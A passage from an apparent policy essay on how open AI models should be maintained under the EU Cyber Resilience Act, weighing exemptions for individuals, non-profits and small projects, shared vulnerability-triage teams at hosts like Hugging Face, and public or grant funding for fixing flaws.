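| Exempt small organisations | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless the law counts the company's staff |
| Exempt models with few users | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Exempting individuals is the simplest rule, and the Cyber Resilience Act already limits the steward role to legal persons. But the exemption would make a group's duties depend on whether it has registered as a legal entity. EleutherAI would have taken on these duties when it registered, even though its members and models had not changed. Other groups might put off registering to avoid the duties, which would make it harder for them to receive grants and hire someone to read vulnerability reports.

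A non-commercial test treats non-commercial groups alike whether or not they have registered. Its weakness is that a company could pay a non-profit to release a model and then sell hosted access to it. This is often legitimate, and a foundation may look after a model better than the company would. It becomes a loophole if the company still decides what the non-profit publishes and when. Lawmakers could close the loophole by treating the two as one entity. The EU's definition of a small enterprise already does this by adding up the staff and turnover of businesses when one controls another. Such a rule would cover a non-profit that the company controls, but not an independent one that gets most of its money from a single donor.

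The Act exempts stewards from fines, which removes the most frightening consequence of non-compliance, but they still have to find out what the law expects of them and pay someone to do it. In Lawson's survey, 14 of the 28 stewards who responded wanted financial support and 11 wanted legal help, though with so few responses these results are only indicative.

Thresholds based on staff or revenue would exempt a model maintained by three people, even if thousands of products depended on it. A threshold based on use would cover that model, but it would not make those three people any more able to handle vulnerability reports. In 2023, EleutherAI and its co-signatories proposed something similar, with heavier duties only for models that were commercially deployed or passed a threshold set by the EU's AI Office.

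A usage threshold would work better as a trigger for help than as a cutoff for an exemption. When a hobbyist's model passed, say, 100,000 downloads a month, the host could offer to have someone read the vulnerability reports about it. An exemption would only excuse the hobbyist from handling those reports, without providing anyone else to do it.

### Shared teams and public money

In 2026, GitHub and Microsoft tried out a shared team that checked thousands of raw findings from AI tools and sent 99 private reports to six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Each project received an average of about 16 reports, which a small team might manage. A host such as Hugging Face could do the same for models by removing duplicates, reproducing each flaw and passing on only the real ones.

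Once flaws are found, someone has to fix them. Saini describes Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that pays researchers to keep working on the flaws they find until a project accepts the fix. It covers more than 30 projects, including curl. A shared team for models could convert unsafe files, write advisories and test popular derivatives. Whether it could retrain a model would depend on what the releaser had published. EleutherAI releases its training data and code along with its weights, so outsiders could do far more for its models than for a typical company's if someone paid for the computing.

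Shared teams also run out of capacity. Saini reports that GitHub made more than 6,000 decisions a month on security advisories in the spring of 2026 and still received more requests than it could review. A host with millions of models would have to choose a few hundred to support, presumably those with the most users. Most hobbyists' models would get no help, though few people would report flaws in them.

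Foundations could run such teams for their members. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that staying outside any umbrella organisation leaves curl a little under-powered but free to do as it likes, so some developers will refuse to join one. Lawson found that among nearly 13,000 software projects, those with contributors from more organisations tended to have better security scores (a correlation of 0.57). This fits the idea that shared responsibility improves security, but well-run projects may simply attract more organisations.

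Companies that depend on free software do not reliably pay for its security. During curl's month off, only customers with a support contract could get a vulnerability looked at, and no new company bought one. Stenberg concludes in *What the bliss taught us* that commercial users were not worried. Relying on a single pool of donations is also risky, as the Node.js bounty stopped when its pool of donations ended.

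The critical vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026 strengthen the case for public funding. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that there were so many that some called the month "Black October". The affected programs included PHP, which runs nearly 70% of websites. Quintin (2026) used the episode to argue for funding open-source software in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

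For models, the cheapest reform would be to change the terms of research grants. A funder that pays for a year of training could set aside some computing time and a small part of one salary for the two years after release. Someone could then reproduce a flaw and post a warning, which BigScience's successors will otherwise have no one to do. Public money can also keep a project going, as it has for Apertus, the Swiss model now on its second version.

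Funders would need to pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them. The Internet Bug Bounty spent 80% of its money on rewards for finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and HackerOne now says this split has to change. Most hobbyists would not receive grants because they rarely apply for them. A hobbyist with a popular model is more likely to get help from the model's host, which already tracks downloads.
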